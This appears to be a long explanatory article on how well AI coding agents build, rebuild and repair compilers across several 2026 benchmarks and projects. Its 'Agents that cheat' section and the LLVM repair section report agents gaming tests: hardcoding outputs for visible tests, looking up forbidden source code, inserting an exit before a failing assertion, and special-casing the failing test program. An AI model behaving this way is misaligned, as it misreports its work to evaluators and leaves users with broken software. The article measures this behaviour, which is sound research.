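### The agent's mistakes

To count the agent's mistakes, Monperrus split the transcript into ten parts and had ten other agents list every defect, with quotations as evidence. A script checked the quotations, and a random sample was checked by hand. The list has 113 defects in the system itself. Of these, 91 were in the toolchain, including 57 in the C compiler.

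Commit messages mention only 59 of the 113 defects. The agent found and fixed the other 54 between commits. Anyone who judges an AI-written compiler by its repository's history, as Lattner partly did with CCC, may therefore see only about half of what went wrong. The 113 also include only the defects that the agent noticed. The study's checks don't include a fuzzer, and fuzzers exposed CCC's miscompilations.

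Forty-five of the 113 defects produced no error message. One was in how the assembler encoded `in`, the x86 instruction that reads data from a device. In 32-bit code, `in` reads 32 bits unless a prefix byte tells the processor to read only 16. The disk driver needed the 16-bit form, but the assembler left out the prefix, so each read took 32 bits instead of 16. The instruction is also valid without the prefix, so neither the assembler nor the processor raised an error. The visible symptom was damage to the superblock, the record that describes the layout of the file system, and nothing about the damage indicated that the assembler was at fault.

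Another defect stayed hidden because programs made the same mistake when writing to an array as when reading from it. To find an array element, a program multiplies the element's index by the size of one element. The assembler dropped the constant from one form of the multiplication instruction, so programs calculated the wrong positions. A program might store an element 20 bytes after the start of the array instead of 12, but it would later read from the same place and get the right value. The agent's own test wrote and read its arrays this way, so it passed. The error surfaced only when a program tried to read its command-line arguments, which the Linux kernel had stored in the right place. The program read from the wrong place and failed to open its input file. The agent corrected the assembler but never strengthened the test.

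The agent ran its four scripted oracles 125 times, and 23 of those runs failed. Fourteen of the failures occurred while the agent was switching the build from the existing tools to its own. The oracle that caught the most failures started the whole operating system, typed commands into it and compared the output with the expected text. Of its 51 runs, 15 failed, compared with 8 of 64 for a set of 16 small C programs.

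Monperrus concludes that an agent is as good as its oracles, but his counts suggest that oracles were only part of the explanation. A scripted run was the first sign of just 25 of the 127 defects on the full list, which includes defects in the tests and the environment. Of the 113 defects in the system itself, 40 showed up when a build failed, mostly because the compiler rejected C that it did not yet support. The agent found another 34 by reading its own code, usually while investigating a failure nearby.

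Twelve defects were in the oracles and the scripts around them. The most dangerous were in commands the agent improvised to check its work, which printed success lines such as `IDENTICAL` even after an earlier step had failed. The agent was misled until it noticed an error line above a success line and reran each step separately. Its test runner had also been skipping one test because nobody had entered the expected result. No automatic check caught either problem, and the agent found both by reading the output carefully, which is normally a reviewer's job.

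### How much did the toolchain have to handle?

The toolchain accepts much less than full C. Its dialect, tinyC, has no numbers wider than 32 bits and only the simplest preprocessor macros. When two of the kernel's files used newer features of C, the agent rewrote the files instead of extending the compiler. CCC didn't have this option because it had to compile Linux unchanged. That helps explain why CCC needed about 100,000 lines and this toolchain only 6,430.

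The operating system runs one task at a time, and no file can be larger than 4 kilobytes. The toolchain runs on Linux. The new system can't run its own compiler because it can't load machine-code programs from disk. When Monperrus asked the agent to install the compiler there, the agent pointed this out, and Monperrus asked for the game instead.

It was also a single session with a single model. Monperrus notes that the session shows such a result is possible, but not how often it would happen.

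### Other systems built from nothing

An earlier project needed even less knowledge from its operator but depended more on existing tools. In *i ran Claude in a loop for three months*, Huntley describes *cursed*, a programming language similar to Go with keywords from Gen Z slang, such as `slay` for a function. Huntley had never written a compiler. The prompt was a single sentence, and Claude could add anything to the language. The compiler produces working programs for three operating systems but relies on LLVM to generate the machine code. When Huntley wrote about it in 2025, the standard library was incomplete and the compiler was not yet self-hosting. Huntley expected that running the loop further would solve the remaining problems if people with compiler experience wrote the prompts.

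The kernel modeled on Windows NT also started from a very short goal, to write a compatible, modern and well-documented kernel in Rust. Claude Fable 5 wrote 5,100 lines in 38 minutes, but the result had no file system and could not run any outside program. According to *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, needed another eight days and about 1,290 edits to get the kernel to run a few unmodified Windows programs. In *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, Suiche acknowledges that the model wrote the tests itself and that nobody had fuzzed the code.

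Gregory Kurtzer, who co-founded the Linux distribution CentOS, supplied more expertise. TechSpot's *CentOS co-founder creates a Linux-compatible kernel in just 11 days* (2026) reports that he set the architecture, the milestones and the criteria for meeting them, while an OpenAI agent wrote, tested and repaired the code. The kernel, Ginux, has about 139,000 lines, including tests, and can start the distribution Rocky Linux 10. It fully supports only 82 of Linux's 375 system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. As with TinyMonOS, running real software exposed bugs that the purpose-built tests had missed.

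Cursor went further in removing people from the work itself when it had agents build a web browser. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026 that hundreds of agents had written more than a million lines in close to a week. Nobody could steer a run once it had started, but people rewrote the instructions between runs, as Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases*. The first design was unsuitable for a full browser. The agents also used outside libraries for parts they were supposed to write, so the instructions for a later run listed the libraries they must not use.

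The published code did not compile at first. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the critic embedding-shapes (2026) also found no clean build among the last 100 commits. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because 100 commits cover only six minutes at the swarm's peak rate of about 1,000 an hour. Cursor had also deliberately let agents commit small errors for others to fix. A week later, Lin demonstrated the browser on Wikipedia and CNN with JavaScript switched off, and it was slow but usable (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). Still, Cursor should have published a version that worked.

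The same critic then built a simpler browser in three days by directing a single agent. The browser has 20,000 lines of code and uses no Rust libraries, although it relies on the operating system to draw text and images. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found it very impressive. Having a person keep the agent on course may have greatly reduced the amount of code needed.

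Cursor's newer system has since produced much stronger evidence that agents can work from a specification alone. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that Cursor gave the system the 835-page SQLite manual and asked it to write a version in Rust. The agents had no access to SQLite's source code, its tests or the internet. Every combination of models that Cursor tried eventually produced a version that passed 100% of a large test suite that the agents did not know existed.

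## How often do agents succeed when they work alone?

CCC, TinyMonOS and Cursor's version of SQLite all worked well enough for somebody to write about them. People seldom publish failed attempts, so even a long list of successes doesn't give a success rate. To measure one, researchers have to choose the tasks and rules in advance, let the agents work alone and count the failures.

In 2026, several groups tested agents working alone, and their results differed widely. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks on one benchmark and none on another, although both benchmarks involved nearly the same job.

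### Rebuilding a program without seeing its code

In both benchmarks, MirrorCode and ProgramBench, an agent receives a finished program and its documentation and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The agent can run the original on any input but can't read its code or use the internet. The score comes from a differential test, which compares the two programs' behavior on the same inputs, including some the agent has never seen.

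Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is the easier of the two. The research group built it with METR, which evaluates AI models, and chose 25 programs, including interpreters, compression tools and Unix utilities. In the best-known result, Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need two to 17 weeks without AI.

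The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but this run counts as a failure because the benchmark requires a solution to pass every test. The failed test covers an edge case in a rarely used command for date annotations. Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect, which seems fair.

According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Failed runs typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. Every model reliably rebuilt the small programs, such as uuid, but none rebuilt the largest. A single run on one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600.

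*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to SQLite, the PHP interpreter and tinycc, a compact C compiler. An agent with access to the source code wrote the tests, a median of 770 per program and 248,853 in total. The agents being evaluated can't see these tests.

When ProgramBench came out on May 6, 2026, none of the nine models tested had solved any of its programs. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Six days later, Lieret (2026) announced the first success in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*. Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks 2* identifies the program as cmatrix, which fills a terminal with falling characters and is among the benchmark's programs least like a compiler.

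Newer models do much better. Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026) gives these results for November 19:

| Model | Average share of tests passed | Programs with at least 95% of tests passed | Programs with all tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 87.8% | 127 of 200 | 38 of 200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.0% | 130 of 200 | 37 of 200 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.4% | 100 of 200 | 11 of 200 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85.3% | 92 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
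| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.7% | 82 of 200 | 5 of 200 |

The best model solves 19% of the programs when it works alone, at an average cost of $47 and about two hours per program. The order of the top two models isn't meaningful, because chance could easily change the number of programs either one solves by five or six.

The 38 may not include tinycc, SQLite or PHP. At launch, every model did best on simple command-line tools and worst on large systems such as PHP and the video converter FFmpeg. The order of difficulty was much the same for all models. If that still holds, most of the 38 are small programs.

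Rebuilding a whole program is also a different skill from repairing one. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 resolved 97% of a set of reported problems in existing programs. With the same simple harness, it fully rebuilt 3% of the programs on ProgramBench.

### One failed test in two thousand

The average pass rates at the top and bottom of the table differ by about four percentage points, while the number of solved programs differs by a factor of more than seven, because a program counts as solved only if it passes every test.

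Suppose a rebuilt program has a 99.9% chance of getting any given test right, and there are 2,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all of them is

0.999^2000 ≈ 13.5%.

If the chance of passing each test rises to 99.99%, the program passes every test about 82% of the time. The benchmark score is now six times higher, though a user would hardly notice the improvement. Programs can therefore almost work even when the score is low, and the score can jump when an agent becomes only modestly more careful.

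Real tests are not independent. If an agent misreads how one command sorts its results, every test that relies on that sorting will fail. In an extreme case, the 2,000 tests would form 100 groups of 20, with each group passing or failing as a block. An agent with a 99.9% chance of passing each group would then have a 0.999^100, or about 90%, chance of a perfect score. The figures in the table show that clustering is strong, because if Fable 5.2 had an independent 87.8% chance of passing each test, it would have almost no chance of solving a program with 770 tests.

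Requiring a program to pass every test is more reasonable for a compiler than for most software. A compiler that fails 5% of its tests is of little use, so "at least 95%" would be a lenient standard for tinycc. CCC still contained basic miscompilations after passing 99% of most of its test suites. However, a failed test isn't necessarily a miscompilation. MirrorCode compares error output as well as results, so a program that words one error message differently fails the whole task.

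Even a copy with a perfect score may be incomplete. ProgramBench's tests for PHP execute 61.6% of the interpreter's lines, close to the 64.6% that PHP's own test suite executes, and the behavior that the remaining lines produce could still contain errors in the copy. The scoring also ignores speed and memory use, so a database as slow as the SQLite that CCC compiled could pass if each test finished in time.

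Yang and colleagues also looked at how the agents organized their code. Among solutions from the launch models that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. Most of these solutions had one to three files. Some of the difference in length is surely due to missing functionality, but the agents also wrote fewer and longer functions. That may be harmless in a program that nobody will change, but a compiler has to be updated to support new processors and new versions of its language.

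### Visible tests and budgets

Opus 4.7 scored 56% on MirrorCode and 0% on ProgramBench. The all-tests rule applies to both, so it can't explain the difference. Part of the gap comes from the choice of programs. MirrorCode includes a group of small ones that every model can handle, and its makers took care to make the tasks fair.

The two benchmarks also differ in the feedback the agent gets. On MirrorCode, according to Epoch AI, the agent has a tool that runs its program against the visible tests whenever it wants. Hidden tests make up only 34% of the total on average. On ProgramBench, the agent can use the original program to find the correct output for any input, but it has to come up with the inputs itself.

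Budget is a third possible explanation, but visible tests may matter more. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program on ProgramBench and $251 on gotree alone. ProgramBench stops a run after 1,000 steps or six hours, while the MirrorCode study set no time limit and allowed a billion tokens even for the smaller programs. However, the ProgramBench limits hardly mattered at launch, because agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. Opus 4.7 stopped with time left, probably because it had no sign that its program was wrong. Nobody has published the experiment that would test this, a rerun of ProgramBench with some of the tests visible.

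Using more tokens on a task doesn't guarantee success. In *SWE-Marathon*, a set of 20 long tasks, the 20% of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the 20% that used the most. This doesn't show that a larger budget hurts, because agents that are struggling use more tokens, but many of the extra tokens were spent repeating the same commands.

All of these runs are autonomous, but agents on MirrorCode get more help than agents on ProgramBench because someone has selected hundreds of inputs that matter. Agents on both benchmarks also have a finished program that gives the right answer for every possible input, whereas Carlini's agents had this only in part.

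### A C compiler in a few hours

The compiler task in *SWE-Marathon* resembles Carlini's project but uses a single agent and allows much less time. The agent must write a C compiler in Rust that produces code for ordinary PC processors. It may use GCC to assemble and link the result but not to compile any C. Three visible test suites contain more than 780 programs, and the scoring adds a fourth that the agent never sees. Across the four suites, the compiler must match GCC in all 896 comparisons. The time limits on the benchmark's tasks range from two to ten hours, and the agents don't know the limit.

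Across all 20 tasks and 1,300 runs, every combination of model and harness succeeded in fewer than 30% of its attempts. No success rate has been published for the compiler alone, and it can't be calculated from the failure analysis. That analysis covers 70 failed attempts at the compiler, but the main experiment included only 65 attempts at it (13 combinations, five runs each), so some of the failures must come from other runs.

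In the 70 failures, 30 agents ran out of time, 19 tried to cheat, 15 submitted a broken or incomplete compiler, 4 stopped too early, and 2 relied on inadequate tests of their own.

In one of the four early stops, Claude Opus 4.7 had a compiler that passed 778 of the 780 visible tests. It noted the two failures, both from GCC's torture tests, but submitted the compiler as final and scored zero. CCC, which passed 99% of the torture tests, would also have scored zero. The task is less demanding than Carlini's in one respect, because the compiler doesn't have to build Linux, but the compiler must pass every test.

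In a run on another task, an agent had to complete an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers can run. The agent wrote its own test script, saw 34,212 passes and no failures, and submitted with confidence. But the official tests included programs that a correct interpreter must reject, and the agent's script had let these through without reporting an error. CCC had the same problem with invalid C. The analysis attributes 526 failures across ten of the tasks to agents, and 524 of these involved some weakness in how the agent checked its work.

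The strongest models in this experiment were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which solve 1% and 0.5% of the programs in ProgramBench. Fable 5.2 solves 19%, so the 30% figure is very likely out of date.

### Front ends from a written standard

In February, *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work from a specification, with no original program to consult. Five of its 22 tasks are front ends, the parts of compilers or interpreters that read source code. The agent receives the official standard, a fixed list of functions to implement and 10% of the tests. It writes the program in MoonBit, a new language with little published code.

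The table shows the share of tests that each front end passed.

| Language | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100% | 100% | 45.3% | 100% |
| Lua | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| Python | 100% | 100% | 60.8% | 0% |
| Scheme | 53.4% | 100% | 54.0% | 91.9% |
| JavaScript | 97.7% | 17.5% | 23.1% | 60.2% |

Eight of these 20 attempts succeeded completely. Over all 22 tasks, which include easier ones such as reading simple data formats, the four models succeeded in 61 of 88 attempts, and GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 19 of its 22. These rates are far higher than those on the other benchmarks, partly because of the rules. An agent had no fixed budget and could submit its program, learn whether it had passed the hidden tests, and try again any number of times.

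The C task is also much smaller than it sounds, because the program only has to parse C and describe the result in a standard format, not generate machine code. GPT-5.3-Codex took 37 minutes and cost about $6, while Opus 4.6, the model behind CCC, took 66 minutes and cost $27. Parsing is the best-understood part of a compiler, and most of the problems that Regehr and others found in CCC were in later stages.

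JavaScript was the hardest language. GPT-5.2-Codex worked on it for 42 hours, wrote 33,302 lines and was still failing 14 of 618 tests when the evaluators took their snapshot. Its successor, which did better overall, spent 45 minutes and passed 17.5%. With only one reported attempt per model and task, this result doesn't show that the newer model can't write a JavaScript front end. The agent may just have stopped early that time. Opus 4.6 wrote nearly 17,000 lines for Python and scored zero. A single fault probably broke the whole submission, since a program of that size would pass some tests if it ran properly at all.

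On the hard tasks, the agents spent more time reading code than writing it. Reading made up 41% of GPT-5.3-Codex's actions and 65% of GPT-5.2-Codex's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in large programs is understanding the existing code.

### Remembered code

Nearly all the programs in MirrorCode and ProgramBench are open source. The models have probably seen many of them in training, so an agent that rebuilds SQLite, for example, may partly be recalling it.

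Epoch AI screened the programs in its benchmark for signs that models had memorized them. Agents succeeded on several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorization can't explain most of the results. Three of the 25 programs are private test targets, but only the benchmark's versions of them are secret, and the models may know similar code.

Yang and colleagues made agents write in a different language from the original, which should make it harder to reproduce remembered code. The scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell noticeably, as one would expect if memory had helped. But all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the others hardly changed. The rule pushed many agents towards Python, which may suit some models better, so the test can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of the language used.

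Using MoonBit guards against copied code more thoroughly, since there is little MoonBit code to copy. A model can still use what it has learned about C parsers written in other languages. The source of that knowledge matters little to someone who wants another C compiler, but these scores may be too optimistic for someone who needs a compiler for a new language or an unusual processor.

### Agents that cheat

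The other threat to the scores is reward hacking. A judge model examined all 1,300 runs of *SWE-Marathon* and found that agents had tried to exploit the scoring in 13.8% of them and had submitted final work containing an exploit in 10.2%. The safeguards caught all of these submissions, and none earned a point. The judge can only detect cheating that leaves traces, so the true rates may be higher.

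GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.7. In one attempt at the C compiler, GPT-5.5 gave up on the harder parts of the language and supplied handwritten outputs that matched the visible tests. Attempts to cheat used between 5% and 45% of the tokens that honest work on the same task required.

When agents with internet access cheat, they mostly do so by looking up the source code. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access, told them not to look up the source code, and had nine judge models review each run. A majority of the judges found violations in 20–36% of the runs by the three stronger models. But the judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks, so the researchers decided to block internet access entirely.

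Known cheats score zero, so they lower the success rates. An agent that cheated on the compiler task might have been able to finish it honestly, or it might have cheated because it was stuck. Preventing cheating takes skilled work. *SWE-Marathon* used adversarial agents to look for loopholes and closed 12 of them before release.

### How quickly is this changing?

Success rates for autonomous work go out of date within months. On ProgramBench, Claude Fable 5 solved 2% of the programs, Fable 5.1 solved 7% and Fable 5.2 solved 19%. Some of that rise comes from counting a program as solved only if it passes every test, but results also improved under a looser threshold. The best model at the benchmark's launch passed 95% of the tests on six programs, and Fable 5.2 does so on 127.

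Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* describes the first version of FrontierSWE, whose tasks included optimizing compilers. Agents worked for an average of 11 hours and failed almost every time. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the September 2026 version, which has 34 tasks, such as rewriting git in Zig, and allows 20 hours for each. It awards partial scores from 0 to 100% and averages them over five runs. This average isn't a success rate, because progress on unfinished tasks also raises it. A score of 50% could mean that half of the tasks are complete or that all of them are half done.

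METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, given in the hours a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks.

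The lowest estimate for gotree is two working weeks, or about 80 hours, yet Opus 4.7's copy failed only one test, even though the model is three releases older than Opus 5.5. The estimate may be too high, and gotree is one of the successes. But an agent rebuilding an existing program can also check each piece of its work against the original, which divides a long job into many short ones with clear answers. Compilers for established languages can be checked in the same way, so they are easier to build without supervision than their size suggests.

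## Can agents extend a mature compiler?

A developer who adds an optimization to LLVM wants better code than the old version produces, so the old version can't supply the expected output. In the 19 recent LLVM changes discussed below, human developers added an average of only 23 lines, but those lines had to follow conventions that bug reports rarely mention.

Researchers who used language models to extend LLVM often started with its backends, which turn IR into machine code for a particular processor. Backends are unusually regular. According to *Large Processor Chip Model* (2025), they all go through the same four steps and describe the processor in the same special-purpose language. A model can therefore write a new backend by imitating existing ones. VEGA, which generates backend functions, and ComBack, a collection of backend code for training models, both relied on this shared structure,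 which optimization rules lack.

### A rule for one bit

*Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on InstCombine, the LLVM pass that matches patterns in code and makes simplifications known as peephole optimizations. Each task in its benchmark, PeepholeBench, published in July 2026, starts from a real report that LLVM had missed an optimization.

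One report concerned code that shifts the number 4 right by x bits and keeps only the last bit. The table shows what happens to 4 (100 in binary) and 15 (1111 in binary).

| x | 4 shifted right by x | Last bit | 15 shifted right by x | Last bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1111 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the number 4, the last bit is 1 only when x is 2, so the compiler can replace both instructions with the test `x == 2`.

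The report mentioned only the number 4, but the human developer who fixed the problem wrote two general rules. If the number is a power of two, 2^k, the last bit is 1 exactly when x = k. If the number is 2^n − 1, which is n ones in binary, the last bit is 1 exactly when x < n. For 15, this gives `x < 4`. Both rules cover LLVM's logical right shift, which fills the empty places with zeros, and its arithmetic right shift, which copies the sign bit.

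A patch by OpenAI's Codex agent handled powers of two only for logical shifts and had no rule for numbers like 15. It solved the reported example, so testing only that example would not have revealed these gaps. Four models made three attempts each at this task, and none of the 12 patches did as well as the human-written patch.

### What counts as a good patch

The 19 tasks come from changes that LLVM accepted after September 1, 2025, which is later than the models' training cutoffs. An agent received the LLVM source code from just before the human change, the bug report, any examples of the code before and after the optimization, and excerpts from the contributor guide. It was told to generalize the optimization and write tests, and it had two hours.

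LLVM's own tests cover only a few cases per change, so Xu and colleagues generated more. Their program randomly altered 270 test cases from the human-written changes. It replaced constants with extreme values, turned additions into subtractions, removed flags such as `nsw`, or made another part of the code use an intermediate result. This produced 18,673 variants, at most 1,000 per task.

For each variant, the tool Alive2 checked whether the optimized code kept the meaning of the original. Another tool, llvm-mca, estimated its cost in processor cycles and in micro-operations, the small steps into which a processor divides its instructions. Write T ⪯ S if code T needs no more cycles and no more micro-operations than code S, and T ≺ S if it also needs fewer of at least one. Replacing S with T is then

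- profitable if T ≺ S,
- neutral if both costs stay the same,
- mixed if one cost falls and the other rises,
- regressive if S ≺ T.

A rewrite is valid if it keeps the original meaning and is not regressive. A patch is valid if its rewrites are valid on all of the task's variants. To match the human patch, it must also never produce code that is regressive compared with the human patch's.

The table shows the share of the 19 tasks on which a model succeeded at least once in three attempts.

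| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM builds with the patch | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Patch passes LLVM's tests for the change | 37% | 47% | 32% | 32% |
| Patch is valid | 68% | 63% | 79% | 68% |
| Patch also matches or beats the human one | 37% | 42% | 37% | 26% |

The agents had no trouble building LLVM. GPT-5.4 produced a valid patch for 15 tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash matched or beat the human patch on eight. With a single attempt, Gemini matched or beat the human patch only 28% of the time. The models' ranking means little, since one task changes a model's score by five percentage points.

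Validity is a weak test because a patch passes even if its rule never applies. Such a patch leaves all code unchanged, which is correct and adds no overhead. On one task, all 12 attempts were valid but none matched the human patch. The last row of the table is a better measure of whether an agent did the job, although it slightly favors the humans because it excludes variants on which the human patch was invalid.

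### What the agents got wrong

Xu and colleagues examined 160 failures in detail. By far the most common problem was a rule that was too narrow, like the one for the number 4. It affected nine tasks for Gemini 3 Flash and 13 for each of the other models. Users would hardly notice these failures, because the compiler misses an optimization it was already missing.

The next most common problem involves the one-use guard, LLVM developers' convention of applying a rule only if the intermediate result has a single use. In the example above, the rule helps because it removes the shift. If another part of the program also needs the shifted number, however, the shift has to stay, and the rule merely replaces the instruction that cuts off the last bit with a slower comparison. Agents left the guard out, added it where it did harm, or confused the functions `hasOneUse` and `hasOneUser`, which give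 different results when a single instruction uses a number twice, as in multiplying it by itself. Every model made such mistakes, on four to six tasks each.

A correct rule can also conflict with an existing one. In one task, an agent's rule rewrote the address calculation (y + a) + 8148 as y + (a + 8148), again without a one-use guard. An older rule changed the result back to the original, and the two rules kept reversing each other, so the compiler hung. The order of the rules matters too. One agent placed its new rule for the one-bit example about 100 lines too early in the file. For some inputs, an existing rule would have reduced the code to the constant `true`, but the agent's rule applied first and left a comparison in the code.

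The most serious failures were miscompilations, some of which involved poison, LLVM's name for a result made meaningless because the code violated a guarantee. For example, marking an addition `nsw` guarantees that it won't overflow. If it does, the result is poison, and usually so is anything computed from it. A rule that adds such a mark without justification can therefore turn a valid result into poison.

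Forgetting to check for a mark is just as dangerous. For example, the mark `samesign` on an unsigned comparison means that both numbers have the same sign, so the compiler can replace the comparison with a signed one. If a rule makes this replacement when the mark is missing, it can change the program's result. An unsigned check of whether −1 is less than 1 returns false, because it treats the bits of −1 as the largest possible number, but a signed check returns true.

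Other miscompilations came from simple logic errors, such as swapping the two outcomes of a condition. Across all causes, GPT-5.4 mini produced miscompilations on seven tasks, GPT-5.4 on five and Gemini 3 Flash on four. The checks found none in Sonnet 4.6's patches.

The agents' patches were also longer, adding a net 27 to 44 lines, compared with 18 for the human patches. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents tend to add a new rule, while humans more often extend an existing one. This would leave more rules to maintain.

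### What the humans got wrong

The human patches also had faults. The patch for the one-bit example has no one-use guard, so it makes some code slower. Nine of the 19 human patches made at least one variant slower, three of them by 100 cycles or more. Users often don't report such regressions, perhaps because the patterns rarely occur in real programs.

In a second comparison, which includes the variants where the human patch was at fault, humans and agents look much alike:

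| | Valid variants | Variants with faster code |
|---|---|---|
| Human patches | 98.4% | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.7% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 97.5% | 8.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash is only 0.7 percentage points behind the humans in the first column, but the gap is larger when the kind of mistake is considered. Gemini's patches caused miscompilations on four tasks, while the human patches caused none. Of the 288 variants on which the human patches were invalid, 287 had slower code and one made the optimizer fail to finish. Sonnet 4.6 also avoided miscompilations, but it sped up little more than half as many variants as the humans did.

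In some cases the agents' patches did better than the human ones. One task was to add a rule that replaces the sum of N copies of x with N × x. An LLVM test applies this rule to eight copies of a single bit. One-bit arithmetic keeps only the last bit of the result, which is always 0 because 8 × x is even. The agents' patches applied the new rule first and reduced the code to the constant 0. With the human patch, an older rule for single bits took priority and produced longer code that counts the ones.

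LLVM's test checked for the text of the longer code, so it rejected the better answer. Seven of the 12 attempts at this task matched or beat the human patch, but only one passed LLVM's tests. Xu and colleagues then submitted a change that reorders the two rules, and it is now part of LLVM.

Agents also found cases that the human developers had missed. A human patch for merging two comparisons of fractional numbers covered only those that are false when one of the numbers is NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0). Several agents also covered the comparisons that are true in that case. Overall, Gemini 3 Flash improved 3.7% of the variants that the human patches did not. An agent could therefore help a human developer even when its own patch isn't good enough to accept.

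### Repairing LLVM's bugs

A developer fixing a bug in LLVM must find its cause before writing a fix. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 334 crashes and miscompilations that LLVM developers had fixed since January 2024. The project, which first appeared in March 2026 as llvm-autofix, tested models from late 2025 on the 229 most recent bugs, with one attempt per bug.

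Each model ran in two agents. One was a general-purpose coding agent with additional LLVM tools. The other was designed for LLVM, based on the researchers' experience of repairing it. For a miscompilation, this second agent paused the compiler in a debugger just before it first changed the program, because in their experience the cause is usually nearby. The model investigated the cause before it started editing.

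Each patch had to pass tests that included the program that triggered the bug and an average of more than 700 others for the affected part of LLVM. An active LLVM maintainer then reviewed every patch that passed. LLVM also requires only one reviewer's approval.

| Model | General agent: passes tests | Reviewer accepts | LLVM agent: passes tests | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.0% | 6.6% | 51.5% | 20.1% |
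| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.9% | 14.4% | 10.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 24.4% | 8.7% | 35.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.2% | 2.2% | 14.4% | 5.2% |

The specialized agent more than doubled GPT-5's success rate, at about $0.60 per bug. People who know LLVM well had decided where the agent should start looking, and this expert help doesn't appear in the patches. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse in the specialized agent because it often got the tool-call format wrong.

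Even in the best combination, the reviewer accepted only 46 of the 118 patches that passed the tests. For the 23 hardest bugs, whose official fixes change several files, the models produced one acceptable patch across all their attempts.

The reviewer sorted the bad patches into three groups, and Zheng and colleagues published an example of each:

- Silencing the alarm. LLVM contains many assertions, which stop the compiler when something that should always be true is false. DeepSeek V3.2 inserted an exit just before a failing assertion, so the compiler no longer reached it.
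- Repairing the wrong place. GPT-5 made one file tolerate a missing value, but the fault was in another file.
- Fixing only the example. Qwen 3 Max added a condition that recognized the structure of the failing program and switched off an optimization for it. The comment above the code began with "Specific fix for the test case".

Zheng and colleagues conclude that miscompilations are harder to fix than crashes. This is true of the share of patches that pass the tests, but with GPT-5 in the specialized agent, 24.6% of miscompilation repairs were accepted and only 18.1% of crash repairs. DeepSeek V3.2 in the general agent had the same reversal. The probable reason is that a patch can pass the tests for a crash by skipping the check that fails. For a miscompilation, the harness uses Alive2 to check that the compiler now translates the failing program correctly, which is much harder to get around.

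For comparison with the 20.1% acceptance rate, reviewers accepted fewer than half of the LLVM developers' own fixes without further corrections. The developers could respond to the criticism and submit again, but GPT-5 could not. In one case, the maintainer judged that GPT-5's patch produced better code than the official fix.

### Passes for machine-learning programs

Compilers for machine-learning programs have more room for improvement, because new models keep combining operations in ways the compilers' developers did not foresee. TorchInductor, the compiler in Meta's machine-learning library PyTorch, turns a model's operations into GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. Starting each kernel takes time, so the compiler tries to combine several operations into one kernel.

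*PassNet* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether agents can write compiler passes. Each pass has a matcher that finds a pattern of operations and a rewriter that replaces it. The benchmark has 200 tasks, built from unusual parts of real models, with 2,060 cases in total. Each task contains on average about ten versions of the same pattern, with different sizes and number formats, and one solution has to work for all of them.

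The score is a geometric mean of speeds relative to running the model without a compiler, which scores 1. The final score averages over stricter and looser settings. Under the strictest, a wrong result counts as a speed of 0.1.

| | Correct cases | Average speed when correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compiler | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TorchInductor | 85.0% | 0.846 | 0.706 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.9% | 0.835 | 0.448 |
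| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.6% | 0.922 | 0.410 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.6% | 0.821 | 0.410 |

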